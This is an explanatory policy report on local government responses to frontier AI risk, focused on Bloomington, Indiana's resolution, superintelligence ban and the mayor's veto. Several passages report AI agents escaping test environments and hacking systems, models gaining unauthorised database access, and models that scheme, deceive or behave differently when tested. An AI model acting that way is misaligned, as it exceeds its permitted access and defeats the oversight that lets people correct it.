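# What municipal and local governments can and cannot do about frontier AI risk

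## What local governments can decide, and what frontier AI risk is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, at great cost, and sell access to people almost everywhere. Frontier AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from these models. Cities, towns and counties have begun to take positions on that risk. Some councils have passed resolutions, and an attempt in Bloomington, Indiana, to ban superintelligence (a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks) ended in a veto. What such measures can achieve depends largely on the kind of harm, where the companies are located, and which powers the local government has.

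### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model. An accident is unintended harm from a model that fails or operates outside the limits its makers had in mind. Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot readily correct or stop it. The boundary between accident and loss of control is not sharp. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It also adds a category of systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, which American laws on frontier AI leave out. The report drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU named members to its advisory panel.

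There are already some small-scale examples of all three forms. For misuse, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points to deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video), which scammers increasingly use because many of the tools are cheap and need no technical skill. For accidents, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page gives the example of a system that malfunctions and misinforms people. One wrong answer does little damage, but the concern grows as more people, or more important systems, rely on the AI.

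Evidence of loss of control is more recent. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes risks that were hypothetical a year earlier as documented concerns. Its examples are models that found and exploited unknown software flaws, and models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a person had told the model to break in, the same event would count as misuse rather than loss of control.

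None of these cases comes near the scale that legislators have in mind. The text of California's statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have done one of the following:

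- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition. The definition matters for cities because harms of this kind cross municipal boundaries. A town that keeps frontier models out of its own offices is hardly safer from a pathogen that someone in another state designed with a model's help.

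### A few developers and 38,704 local governments

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and access to capital to keep advancing models. State laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models exceed that threshold, and cites analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This growth may not bring many more companies, since one developer can release several models a year.

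Most of the world's leading AI companies and research labs are in California, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. When the White House sought safety commitments from the industry in September 2026, it needed only six firms, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia was included mainly because it designs the chips. Some capable developers, such as DeepSeek in China, are mostly beyond the reach of American legislatures.

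The United States had 91,438 local governments in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026). Of these, 38,704 were general-purpose governments, which run police and fire services, roads, water and sewers, sanitation and parks. They comprised 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities and 16,184 townships. The other 52,734 were school districts and special districts, which provide a service such as a utility, a library or fire protection and do not answer to a city council. A council that wants to use the local water supply or fire service as leverage may therefore find that a separate district controls it.

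Few local governments have a frontier AI developer inside their borders. More have, or may soon have, a data centre (a building full of the computers on which companies train and run models), and disputes over those sites are about land, power and permits. But people in a town of 5,000 with neither a developer nor a data centre can use the same model over the internet as people in San Francisco.

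A state faces the same geography but has more bargaining power. Crowell & Moring note that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. A company would be reluctant to give up California's customers, but it could give up one small town's with almost no effect on its business. The town would therefore have less bargaining power even if it had the same legal authority as a state.

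### What a local government can do

Local measures are either symbolic or binding. Symbolic measures work, if at all, through persuasion or example, while binding measures legally require or forbid something. The table classifies the main instruments this way, though the details vary by state.

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution: a formal statement by a council that expresses a view or makes a request | Usually a state legislature, Congress or a company | No private person |
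| Ordinance: a local law that the municipality can enforce, usually by fines | People and businesses inside the municipality | Yes, where higher law leaves room |
| Zoning and permits | Anyone who wants to build on or use land there | Yes, for that site |
| Utilities and tax breaks | Customers of a city-owned utility; firms that want a tax reduction | Yes, through the terms of service or the agreement |
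| Purchasing | City departments; suppliers that want the city's business | Departments, yes; a supplier can walk away |
| Pension investment | The fund's managers; indirectly, the companies it invests in | The fund, yes; the companies feel only pressure |
| Lawsuits | Any defendant over whom a court has jurisdiction, local or not | Only through a judgment or a settlement |
| Emergency services | City staff and residents | Staff, yes; AI developers, no |

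A resolution can address any subject. The National League of Cities' *Local Principles for the Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a fair example of one, although an association of cities adopted it rather than a single council. It asked Congress for a regulatory framework and asked the federal government to require safety testing of AI tools, to valid third-party standards, before their public release. For cities, it claimed only the authority to decide how far to adopt AI in municipal operations, including the authority to prohibit particular technologies. Even the cities' own lobby thus treated the safety of the models as a federal responsibility.

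A city can enforce an ordinance with penalties, but only within its own limits. If a council bans the training of some class of model, the ban affects only developers who would have trained one there, and most towns have none. Zoning gives a city more influence when a company wants land there. With purchasing and pension rules, the city acts as a customer or investor rather than a lawmaker. It can bind itself with some confidence, but a supplier may not change its conduct unless the city's business is worth enough.

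The National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power* sorts local discretion into four areas: the form of government, its functions, its finances and its personnel. States typically allow cities the most freedom over form and the least over finance. Brackney's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* gives an example. John Hamilton, then the mayor of Bloomington, Indiana, believed residents would support a modest income tax to pay for better bus service, but the city could not impose one without specific permission from the state, which declined to give it.

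Lawsuits are the one binding tool on the list that can easily reach a company with no presence in the city. They can also lead legislators to restrict what cities can do. Jody Madeira, a law professor at Indiana University whom Brackney interviewed, recalls that after cities sued gun manufacturers and sellers for negligence, the industry's lobby pressed state legislators for laws that took firearms policy away from cities, and Congress passed a statute that shielded law-abiding manufacturers from such suits.

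A binding measure does not necessarily affect frontier AI risk more than a symbolic one. A rule about which chatbot the parks department may use is binding but has almost no effect on that risk. A resolution binds nobody, yet it could matter more than any ordinance if enough legislators took its advice. Emergency planning doesn't fit well in either category, since it leaves the models unchanged and tries to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

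### Where a city's authority comes from

The United States Constitution does not mention local governments. Cities get their powers from their states, and each state grants them differently, so the National League of Cities describes more than fifty different legal and political situations. Dillon's rule and home rule are opposing principles for how much power a state gives its cities, and a state can take power back through preemption.

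Under Dillon's rule, a city has only the powers that the state has expressly granted, those that follow necessarily from the grant, and those that are indispensable, not merely convenient, to the city's purposes. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a city has a power, it does not have it. The rule is named after John F. Dillon, an Iowa judge who set it out in 1868. In practice, local officials have to ask the state legislature for authority one bill at a time, which was a serious handicap in the late nineteenth century, when legislatures met only for short sessions every two years. A city under a strict version of the rule would need to find an existing grant of power before it could pass any ordinance on AI.

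Unlike Dillon's rule, home rule lets a city act on local matters without first asking the state. The state grants its municipalities general lawmaking power, within limits it sets. Many states adopted home rule in the early 1900s because Dillon's rule was so rigid. The grant may be in the state constitution, in a statute or in both. In Kansas, for instance, cities hold home rule directly from the people, while counties hold it only by statute, according to the Mid-America Regional Council (2024). Home rule and Dillon's rule often coexist in the same state, and courts continue to decide where one gives way to the other. Home rule usually does not help when state law expressly forbids what a city wants to do.

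Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. A federal law can displace state and local ones, and a state law can displace local ones. Brackney describes how a residents' group in Bloomington, Indiana, began working with city leaders in 2014 to phase out plastic shopping bags and spent long hours on research and drafting. In January 2016 state legislators introduced a bill to remove local governments' power to adopt such ordinances, and it had passed by March. With frontier AI, two states moved to preempt local rules before cities acted. California's SB 53 displaces any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly wrote into its bill that regulating frontier models is "an exclusive power and function of the State". New York's law does not address preemption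 of local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The rules above city level in late 2026

Advocates of local action say they are filling a gap, though some rules already exist. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws, according to a comparison by Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Only California's law is in force so far; the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, though in July 2025 the Senate struck out a proposed ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The White House instead has an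 accord in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The firms have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these regimes. According to CSIS, it covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, and requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. None of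 these rules requires a developer to get government permission before training a more capable model.

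## Bloomington, Indiana: a resolution, a ban on superintelligence and a veto

Bloomington is a city of about 80,000 people in southern Indiana and home to the main campus of Indiana University (IU). It is the most developed case so far of a city trying to act on frontier AI risk. Between 2023 and 2026 Dave Rollo, a member of its nine-seat Common Council, sponsored three measures on advanced AI. He withdrew the first, a resolution, in 2023 for lack of support. The council unanimously passed a similar resolution in June 2026. In November it passed an ordinance banning superintelligence, but Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance.

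### The resolution Rollo withdrew in 2023

Rollo's first resolution called for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that would match and then surpass human abilities in every cognitive domain. The moratorium would last until there was a guarantee that AGI would align with human values and well-being, according to the Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023). The measure was purely symbolic. If it had passed, its only immediate effect would have been for the city clerk to send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and President Joe Biden.

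Indiana University objected anyway. About six hours before the meeting, the council's attorney, Stephen Lucas, emailed councilmembers the university's concerns about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding IU receives", according to *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*, a report by the local news site The B Square Bulletin. The university did not specify the impacts. Kirk White, a vice provost and former councilmember, attended the meeting but did not speak.

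Local business groups were also unenthusiastic. Jen Pearl, the president of the Bloomington Economic Development Corporation, told the council that the city should lead on AI by working with IU's researchers instead of simply calling for a moratorium. John Fernandez, a former mayor who worked for The Mill, a local centre for start-ups, made a similar case in an email to Rollo. Fernandez hoped to use talent and research from IU's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering to bring jobs to the city, and doubted that the resolution "sends a very good message".

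No one on the council disputed that concern about AI was legitimate. Jim Sims asked what it would mean to align a machine with human values when people have treated each other so badly, and Rollo agreed that alignment would be very difficult. Susan Sandberg supported the resolution. Steve Volan did not expect it to move the state to act, especially when the state's flagship university, normally sympathetic to the city, opposed it. After an hour, Rollo saw that the resolution probably lacked the votes to pass and asked to withdraw it, and the council agreed.

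The university never explained its funding concern, so it is hard to judge how serious it was. A city resolution cannot cancel a research grant, but the university may have worried that the city's opposition would put off funders, or that a federal moratorium would cover its own projects. Volan's reasoning shows more clearly why the objection mattered. The resolution could work only by persuading people in the state capital and in Washington, and the local institution with the most credibility on AI objected to it.

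Peter Dorfman, a resident, suggested that the city resolve never to use AI trained on discriminatory data for hiring or financial decisions. The city could have done this by itself, but doing so would not have addressed the extinction risk that worried Rollo.

### Resolution 2026-10

Rollo tried again three years later, and on June 10, 2026 the council adopted Resolution 2026-10 by a roll-call vote of 9–0, as the clerk recorded in the Bloomington Common Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026). The full text, in the Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has six operative sections:

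1. Elected officials at every level should fully understand AI and its hazards, including catastrophic risk.
2. Other local governments should join Bloomington in raising awareness of the dangers of AGI and in developing shared democratic safeguards.
3. Federal representatives should determine how large an existential threat AGI poses, and consider whether humans could control a system much more intelligent than they are.
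4. Federal representatives should impose a moratorium on AGI development unless there is a guarantee that AGI presents no extinction risk.
5. Federal representatives should seek international agreements so that other countries adopt and follow the same rules.
6. The city clerk must send the resolution to both houses of the Indiana General Assembly, the governor, Indiana's congressional delegation and the President.

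The resolution requires only the clerk to act. It leaves the analysis of existential risks from AI to federal representatives, although a later news report, WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), described it as directing city officials to do that analysis. The standard in the fourth section is very demanding. Engineers rarely guarantee that a complex technology is free of a given risk, so a moratorium on those terms could last indefinitely.

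Thomson appears to have signed the resolution. The clerk presented it to her on June 16, and the line beginning "Signed and approved by me" is filled in by hand on the filed copy, though the date is hard to read. The official entry for the measure, the City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists it as adopted.

Turnover on the council may be one reason the 2023 resolution was withdrawn while the 2026 one, with a nearly identical synopsis, passed unanimously. Sims, Volan, Sandberg and Sue Sgambelluri, who presided over the 2023 meeting, had all left the council by 2026. Its new president was Isak Nti Asare, who in 2023 was a candidate for the council and co-directed a programme on cybersecurity and global policy at IU. He had also co-written a plan for how Stockton, California, should prepare for AI.

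Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026) reports that Rollo had also contacted the university's Luddy School, where researchers were working on AI safety. It mentions no objection from IU this time.

The arguments had also changed since 2023. Rollo's text from that year, filed as Bloomington Common Council (2023), cited Goldman Sachs on economic growth and the RAND Corporation on deepfakes and disinformation. The 2026 preamble focuses on extinction and loss of control, and lists tests in which models schemed, deceived people and escaped containment. It also cites AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 25%, and five days before the vote, according to the preamble, Anthropic had called for a global pause on developing the most powerful systems. A councilmember in 2026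 could therefore support a moratorium without taking a position that every AI company rejected.

The preamble has some errors. It cites an OpenAI article from May 2018 for a figure on the growth of computing power between 2012 and 2019. It dates a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, to September 22, 2025, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on October 22. It also presents an essay from March 2023 as a reply to that later statement. These errors don't change what the council asked for, but accurate citations matter in a measure that relies entirely on persuasion.

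### What Ordinance 2026-29 would have banned

The resolution only made requests, but on November 4, 2026 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to pass Ordinance 2026-29, which would have prohibited distributing and deploying artificial superintelligence within city limits. According to WBIW, Rollo consulted industry experts while drafting it and intended the ban to be temporary, in the absence of state and federal legislation. That premise was fair for Indiana, which has no equivalent of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

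In *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, Ethan Sandweiss of Indiana Public Media (2026) distinguished superintelligence from AI in general. He reported that the term covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously. Two weeks after the vote, Rollo described it a little differently, as an autonomous system that can outperform humans across virtually all cognitive fields and improve its underlying technology without continuous human supervision. A system slightly better than an ordinary person at everything could fit Rollo's description but not the one Sandweiss reported, which requires vastly outperforming any human.

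The prohibition, as reported, covers distribution and deployment but does not mention research or development, so it would probably not affect most university work. But a researcher who runs a system on a university server for colleagues to use could arguably be deploying it, so the ban could still apply to some work at IU.

The ban's effect on ordinary users is also unclear. Smith (2026), in *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It*, a critical article on the conservative site RedState, described the ban as covering access through browsers and apps. But the Russian news site Life.ru reported in *В американском Блумингтоне вводят запрет искусственного сверхинтеллекта* (2026) that the restrictions do not affect ordinary users of AI tools. Both could be right, because a company that offered a superintelligent system to Bloomington residents through a website might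 break the law even if the residents who used it did not.

The council amended the ordinance before the final vote to narrow its scope and to answer concerns about ordinary users (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The city could enforce the ban through civil penalties or refer a violation to the Monroe County prosecutor.

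### Could an inspector tell which system is banned?

Suppose the city sent an inspector to check two systems. One is a commercial model that a local software firm rents over the internet. The other is a hypothetical system, also sold over the internet, that can redesign itself and outperforms people at nearly everything. The table applies Rollo's description to both.

| Part of the definition | Commercial model today | Hypothetical self-improving system | What the inspector could observe |
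|---|---|---|---|
| Acts autonomously | Often, if a customer sets it up as an agent | Yes | Quite a lot, by watching it work |
| Outperforms humans across virtually all cognitive fields | In some fields but not in others | Yes, by assumption | Test scores, but no agreed pass mark |
| Improves its own technology without continuous human supervision | Not as sold, though it may help its developer build a successor | Yes, by assumption | Very little, since the work happens at the developer's site |

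The inspector can probably reach the right answer about the commercial model today. The model still fails at enough tasks that few people would call it superintelligent, and the customer's copy does not rebuild itself. But this judgment relies on general agreement that superintelligence has not arrived, and it gives the inspector no test to apply to later models.

The second row of the table would cause trouble first, because two competent inspectors could disagree for years about whether it applies to the same model. A model may beat every mathematician and still misread a simple diagram. The inspector would need to know which fields count, how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

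Self-improvement is even harder to check from Bloomington. The developer would do this work in its own data centres and could then sell residents a copy that never changes, which would look much like any other chatbot in a browser. It is unclear whether such a copy is still "capable" of improving itself. Developers already use models to help write code for new models, as the council noted in June when it warned of "recursive self-improvement". A city inspector has no way to see how closely the company's engineers check that work, and so cannot tell whether human supervision of it is continuous.

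The system might also hide its abilities. In the preamble to its June resolution, the council listed models that alter their behaviour when they detect a test. A hypothetical system advanced enough to recognise an inspection might pass it by doing the same.

In practice the inspector would depend on the developer to say what it had built. Other ways of drawing the line avoid some of this difficulty, but each has a cost:

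- A council could borrow the computing threshold from state frontier AI laws, which a developer can check by calculation. But a ban at that level would cover some commercial models already on sale, and Rollo says local businesses should keep their tools.
- When Congress banned assault weapons in 1994, it identified some by make and model and others by specific features. A council could list AI systems by name, but no superintelligent system yet exists to put on the list, and the council would have to keep updating it.
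- A council could make the ban depend on a finding by a national regulator. This would spare the city any testing, but the United States has no regulator whose job is to make that finding.

Proposals for international control tend to apply restrictions much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting the advance of dangerous capabilities while keeping current, safe applications available. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. It would stop developers before anyone had a superintelligent system to sell. Bloomington's ordinance would apply only once such a system was on offer in the city. On Rollo's own view of the danger, a local fine might be of little use by then.

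### The mayor's objections and Rollo's replies

The clerk presented the ordinance to Thomson on November 9 at 5:13 p.m., which gave the mayor ten days to act. On the afternoon of November 19, shortly before the deadline, Thomson announced that she would not sign it. Under Indiana law, an ordinance that the mayor neither signs nor returns counts as vetoed.

Thomson accepted that increasingly autonomous AI poses risks that "deserve serious consideration" and credited the ordinance with helping a national conversation. But she made several objections in her full statement, which appears in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026).

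The most political objection was economic. Bloomington wants more high-skill jobs, and Thomson argued that an unnecessary barrier could discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing there. Rollo had tried to counter this argument in advance at a council meeting the night before, saying that superintelligence is "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU". He praised the university's approach to AI as human-centred and said that the technology he wanted to ban did not yet exist.

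Rollo is probably right that the ordinance would not have stopped any Bloomington business from doing what it does now. But investors respond to uncertainty as well as to prohibitions, and they would face the same difficulties as the inspector. Askins made much the same point, writing that the outcome depends on whether researchers and investors find Rollo's explanation reassuring or worry about a ban with unsettled technical boundaries. There was no evidence either way. Neither Thomson nor the university, in 2023, identified a company or grant that Bloomington would lose.

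Thomson also questioned how the city would identify violations, what enforcement would require and what authority the city had to regulate, which depends on Indiana's home-rule law. The council's earlier amendments had evidently not satisfied her, but Rollo offered to revise the text to address these questions. Thomson said she had discussed the ordinance with him at length and appreciated his openness to changes, and Rollo told Askins he was still optimistic about a version she might sign.

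Thomson's last specific objection was that enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity, which she found "especially troubling" after its recent work to protect residents from government surveillance. Three weeks before it passed the AI ordinance, the council had voted 7–0 to ban licence-plate readers (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*).

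How much monitoring the city would need depends on whom the ban targets. If a company openly advertised a superintelligent service, the city could find out from the company's website and would have no reason to watch residents. A system that someone ran privately on their own computers would be much harder to find without intrusive searches. The council could have reduced Thomson's concern by limiting the ban to commercial suppliers, but the ban would then not have covered private deployments.

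More broadly, Thomson objected that a law should do more than state a principle. Rollo's answer mainly stressed urgency, calling superintelligent AI "a deadly risk for everyone" and saying that society was racing towards it. These positions are compatible, since the risk could be as serious as Rollo believes and the ordinance could still be unenforceable. In that case, the ordinance's value would lie in publicity, and a resolution could have provided some of that without the legal problems.

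### The override vote

The council could try to override the veto at its next regular meeting, on December 2. An override needed six of nine votes. Seven members had supported the ordinance, so an override could pass even if one of them and both absent members voted no. As of December 5, 2026, no news outlet had reported an override vote. Without an override, the ordinance has no legal force.

The same council's record under Thomson is only a rough guide to how it might vote, because the vetoes it overrode were of symbolic resolutions that cost the city little to adopt. In 2024 it voted 9–0 to override her veto of a resolution calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council overrides mayor’s veto of resolution on Gaza*. That year it also overrode her veto of a resolution against a water pipeline, by 7–0 with one abstention, after two members changed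 their votes, according to the Bulletin's *2 change votes, Bloomington city council overrides mayoral veto of anti-pipeline resolution*.

In July 2026 the council fell two votes short of overriding a veto of an ordinance that would have closed part of Kirkwood Avenue to cars every year, splitting 4–4, according to Indiana Public Media's *City council fails to override mayor’s veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026). But that ordinance had passed by only 5–4, so the AI ordinance started with much more support. Rollo wanted to work with Thomson on a new draft, which was a reason to let the veto of the AI ordinance stand even if the council had the votes to override it.

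### Has anyone followed Bloomington?

The June resolution invited other local governments to join, and after the November vote local leaders told WBIW that they hoped other cities and higher legislative bodies would set similar standards. The ordinance got attention well beyond Indiana. Life.ru covered it in Russia before the mayor had decided whether to sign it, and Sandweiss reported that people mocked it.

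WBIW named no city that had followed Bloomington's example. In early December 2026, no reliable count of local measures on superintelligence or an AI pause was available for the United States or for British councils. A month would have been very little time for other cities to act, since Bloomington itself took almost three years to get from its withdrawn resolution to one that passed, and another five months to reach the ordinance.

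On September 3, 2026, between Bloomington's resolution and its ordinance, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a federal bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Representative Greg Casar of Texas co-sponsored the bill. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would also create a cabinet-level agency, according to Sanders' office. Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, judged in September that the bill was unlikely to progress because it conflicted with the agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

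The bill resembles what Bloomington requested in June, but there is no evidence that the request led to the bill. The clerk's mailing list covered Indiana's delegation and the President, and neither Sanders nor Casar represents Indiana. Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own words. Bloomington's preamble also relied on warnings from those companies, so the simplest explanation is that Rollo and Sanders were reacting to the same events.

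Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also defines superintelligence differently. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The performance test is much easier to meet than Bloomington's, since a system need only match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. Some commercial models might already qualify. Rollo could plausibly tell local businesses that his ban would not affect the tools they use, but Sanders and Casar would have a harder time saying so.

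## Three views of what local action can achieve

People in Bloomington disagreed about the wording of an ordinance and about what the city could achieve. Rollo wanted the city to influence other governments. Peter Dorfman, the resident who spoke at the 2023 meeting, wanted the council to set rules for the city's own use of AI. Thomson doubted that the city could enforce a ban. Campaigners, officials and scholars elsewhere take similar positions, which this report calls the persuasion view, the own-powers view and the sceptical view.

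The views overlap. A councilmember could think a local ban on superintelligence is pointless and still vote for a resolution, or could support both and also want better purchasing rules. Each view depends on several premises, numbered 1 to 16 below, and some could be true while others are false.

### The persuasion view

On this view, a local measure matters mainly for what it leads other people to do. A council acts, residents argue about it and journalists report it. Other councils copy the measure. State legislators and national parties then see that voters care, and eventually Congress passes a law or the government negotiates a treaty. The Bloomington Common Council's June resolution covers nearly all of this sequence by appealing to other councils and to federal representatives. Sanders's bill is the kind of national response the council hoped for. According to Axios, the bill would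 also direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

Rollo holds this view most clearly, and Sandweiss reported that the November ban was meant to spur action elsewhere. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI, works on a similar theory. It has volunteers in dozens of cities and calls local organising "the heart and soul" of its movement. Its American branch, PauseAI US, wants federal and state safeguards and a global treaty against smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe. It expects grassroots pressure on lawmakers to play "a pivotal role". Neither group's case depends on city councils in particular, since volunteers can lobby a member of Congress directly, but a council vote is one way to show that they have support.

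The view has five premises:

1. Residents, journalists and other politicians notice when a council acts on frontier AI.
2. Other councils follow.
3. State and national politicians do more because of local measures than they would have done anyway.
4. A measure can have this influence even if nobody can enforce it or a court strikes it down.
5. The national response is strong enough, and comes soon enough, to reduce the risk.

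*Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes premise 4 the furthest. It suggests that campaigners add clauses about frontier models to local data-centre bans. In an imagined conversation, the author asks a relative who is a county commissioner to forbid AI companies from shipping untested models to the county. The commissioner objects that this is more of a state matter. The author doesn't care, and just wants people "thinking about what an 'untested model' is". Even a failed ballot measure would put the message in front of many voters. The author does not think a data-centre moratorium is good policy, but would tolerate parts of one to strengthen the coalition against AI.

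This tactic might work because many people already bring wider worries to data-centre disputes. Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026) found that fears about the future of AI were driving opposition even to fairly small projects in several communities around Minneapolis and St Paul. One suburb, Inver Grove Heights, imposed a moratorium amid a backlash against a proposed 5-megawatt facility. But residents who joined a campaign over their electricity bills might resent a clause about frontier models, particularly if it gave a court a reason to strike down the whole measure.

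On the persuasion view, a resolution can be worth passing even if it is unlikely to lead to a national law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that press attention, copying by other councils, a national response and an adequate national law each follow from the step before one time in five. One resolution in 625 would then lead to an adequate law. Passing a resolution takes a council a few hours and some postage, so someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously could still think it worthwhile. This reasoning fails if the resolution also has a comparable chance of making a good national law less likely.

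### How a policy spreads

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to its peers or to state and national governments. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied anti-smoking policies in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for four mechanisms: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion by state governments. These mechanisms would work rather differently for frontier AI.

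Learning means a city looks at what happened to earlier adopters before it decides. A ban on superintelligence offers little to learn from, because no superintelligent system exists yet for it to keep out. Other councils could still learn about the politics, such as whether employers left, whether the state intervened and whether the ban's sponsor kept their seat.

Competition means that a city considers how its policy will affect its economy relative to nearby cities. This often discourages restrictions, since customers or investors could go to a neighbour that has none. But it could encourage restrictions on data centres. If one county blocks them, developers may look next door, which gives the neighbouring county a reason to act quickly.

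Imitation means copying a larger city without much attention to results. Bloomington is too small to be an obvious model for Chicago, though it might be one for other university towns. Copied resolutions also might not last. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical* reports Shipan's finding that anti-smoking policies tended to be short-lived where cities had imitated larger peers instead of learning from early adopters.

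A state can use coercion to spread a policy or to stop it. California and Illinois have so far used their power to stop local rules on frontier developers.

Premise 3 depends more on whether policies also spread upward. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) describes two opposite possibilities. Local laws could make state action more likely (a snowball effect), for example because legislators see that a policy is popular and workable. They could also make it less likely (a pressure valve effect), because the people who most wanted a law already have one where they live.

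Local laws may reduce pressure for state or national action less with frontier AI than with smoking. A smoke-free restaurant gives diners cleaner air immediately, so they have less need of a state law. A local ban on superintelligence leaves residents about as exposed as before. Residents who understand this will keep asking for national action, though those who think the ban has dealt with the problem might not.

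### Ostrom's case for many centres of decision

Another theoretical argument for local action comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Climate change looks like a problem that only a global agreement can solve, because any place that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets a tiny share of the benefit. Each place therefore has an incentive to free-ride on the cuts others make.

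Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, argued for "polycentric" action, meaning action at many levels. Ostrom thought policies adopted only at a global scale were unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms for collective action to work, and that handing the problem to a single governmental unit would not remove the incentive to free-ride. Many centres of decision let people try different strategies and compare their costs and benefits. Ostrom also thought small and medium-sized units were better at getting others to take responsibility, provided information networks and monitoring linked them at all levels.

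Other scholars have extended the argument. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, attributed interest in policies below the global level to the lack of progress in global negotiations. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists at least six advantages of polycentric systems, including competition and cooperation between decision makers and perceptions of legitimacy.

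Part of this applies poorly to frontier AI. When a town cuts its emissions by a tonne, global emissions fall by a tonne unless someone else emits it instead, so many small cuts add up to a partial solution. A local ban on superintelligence usually prevents nothing, because nobody was going to build it there, so even a thousand such bans would not add up in the same way.

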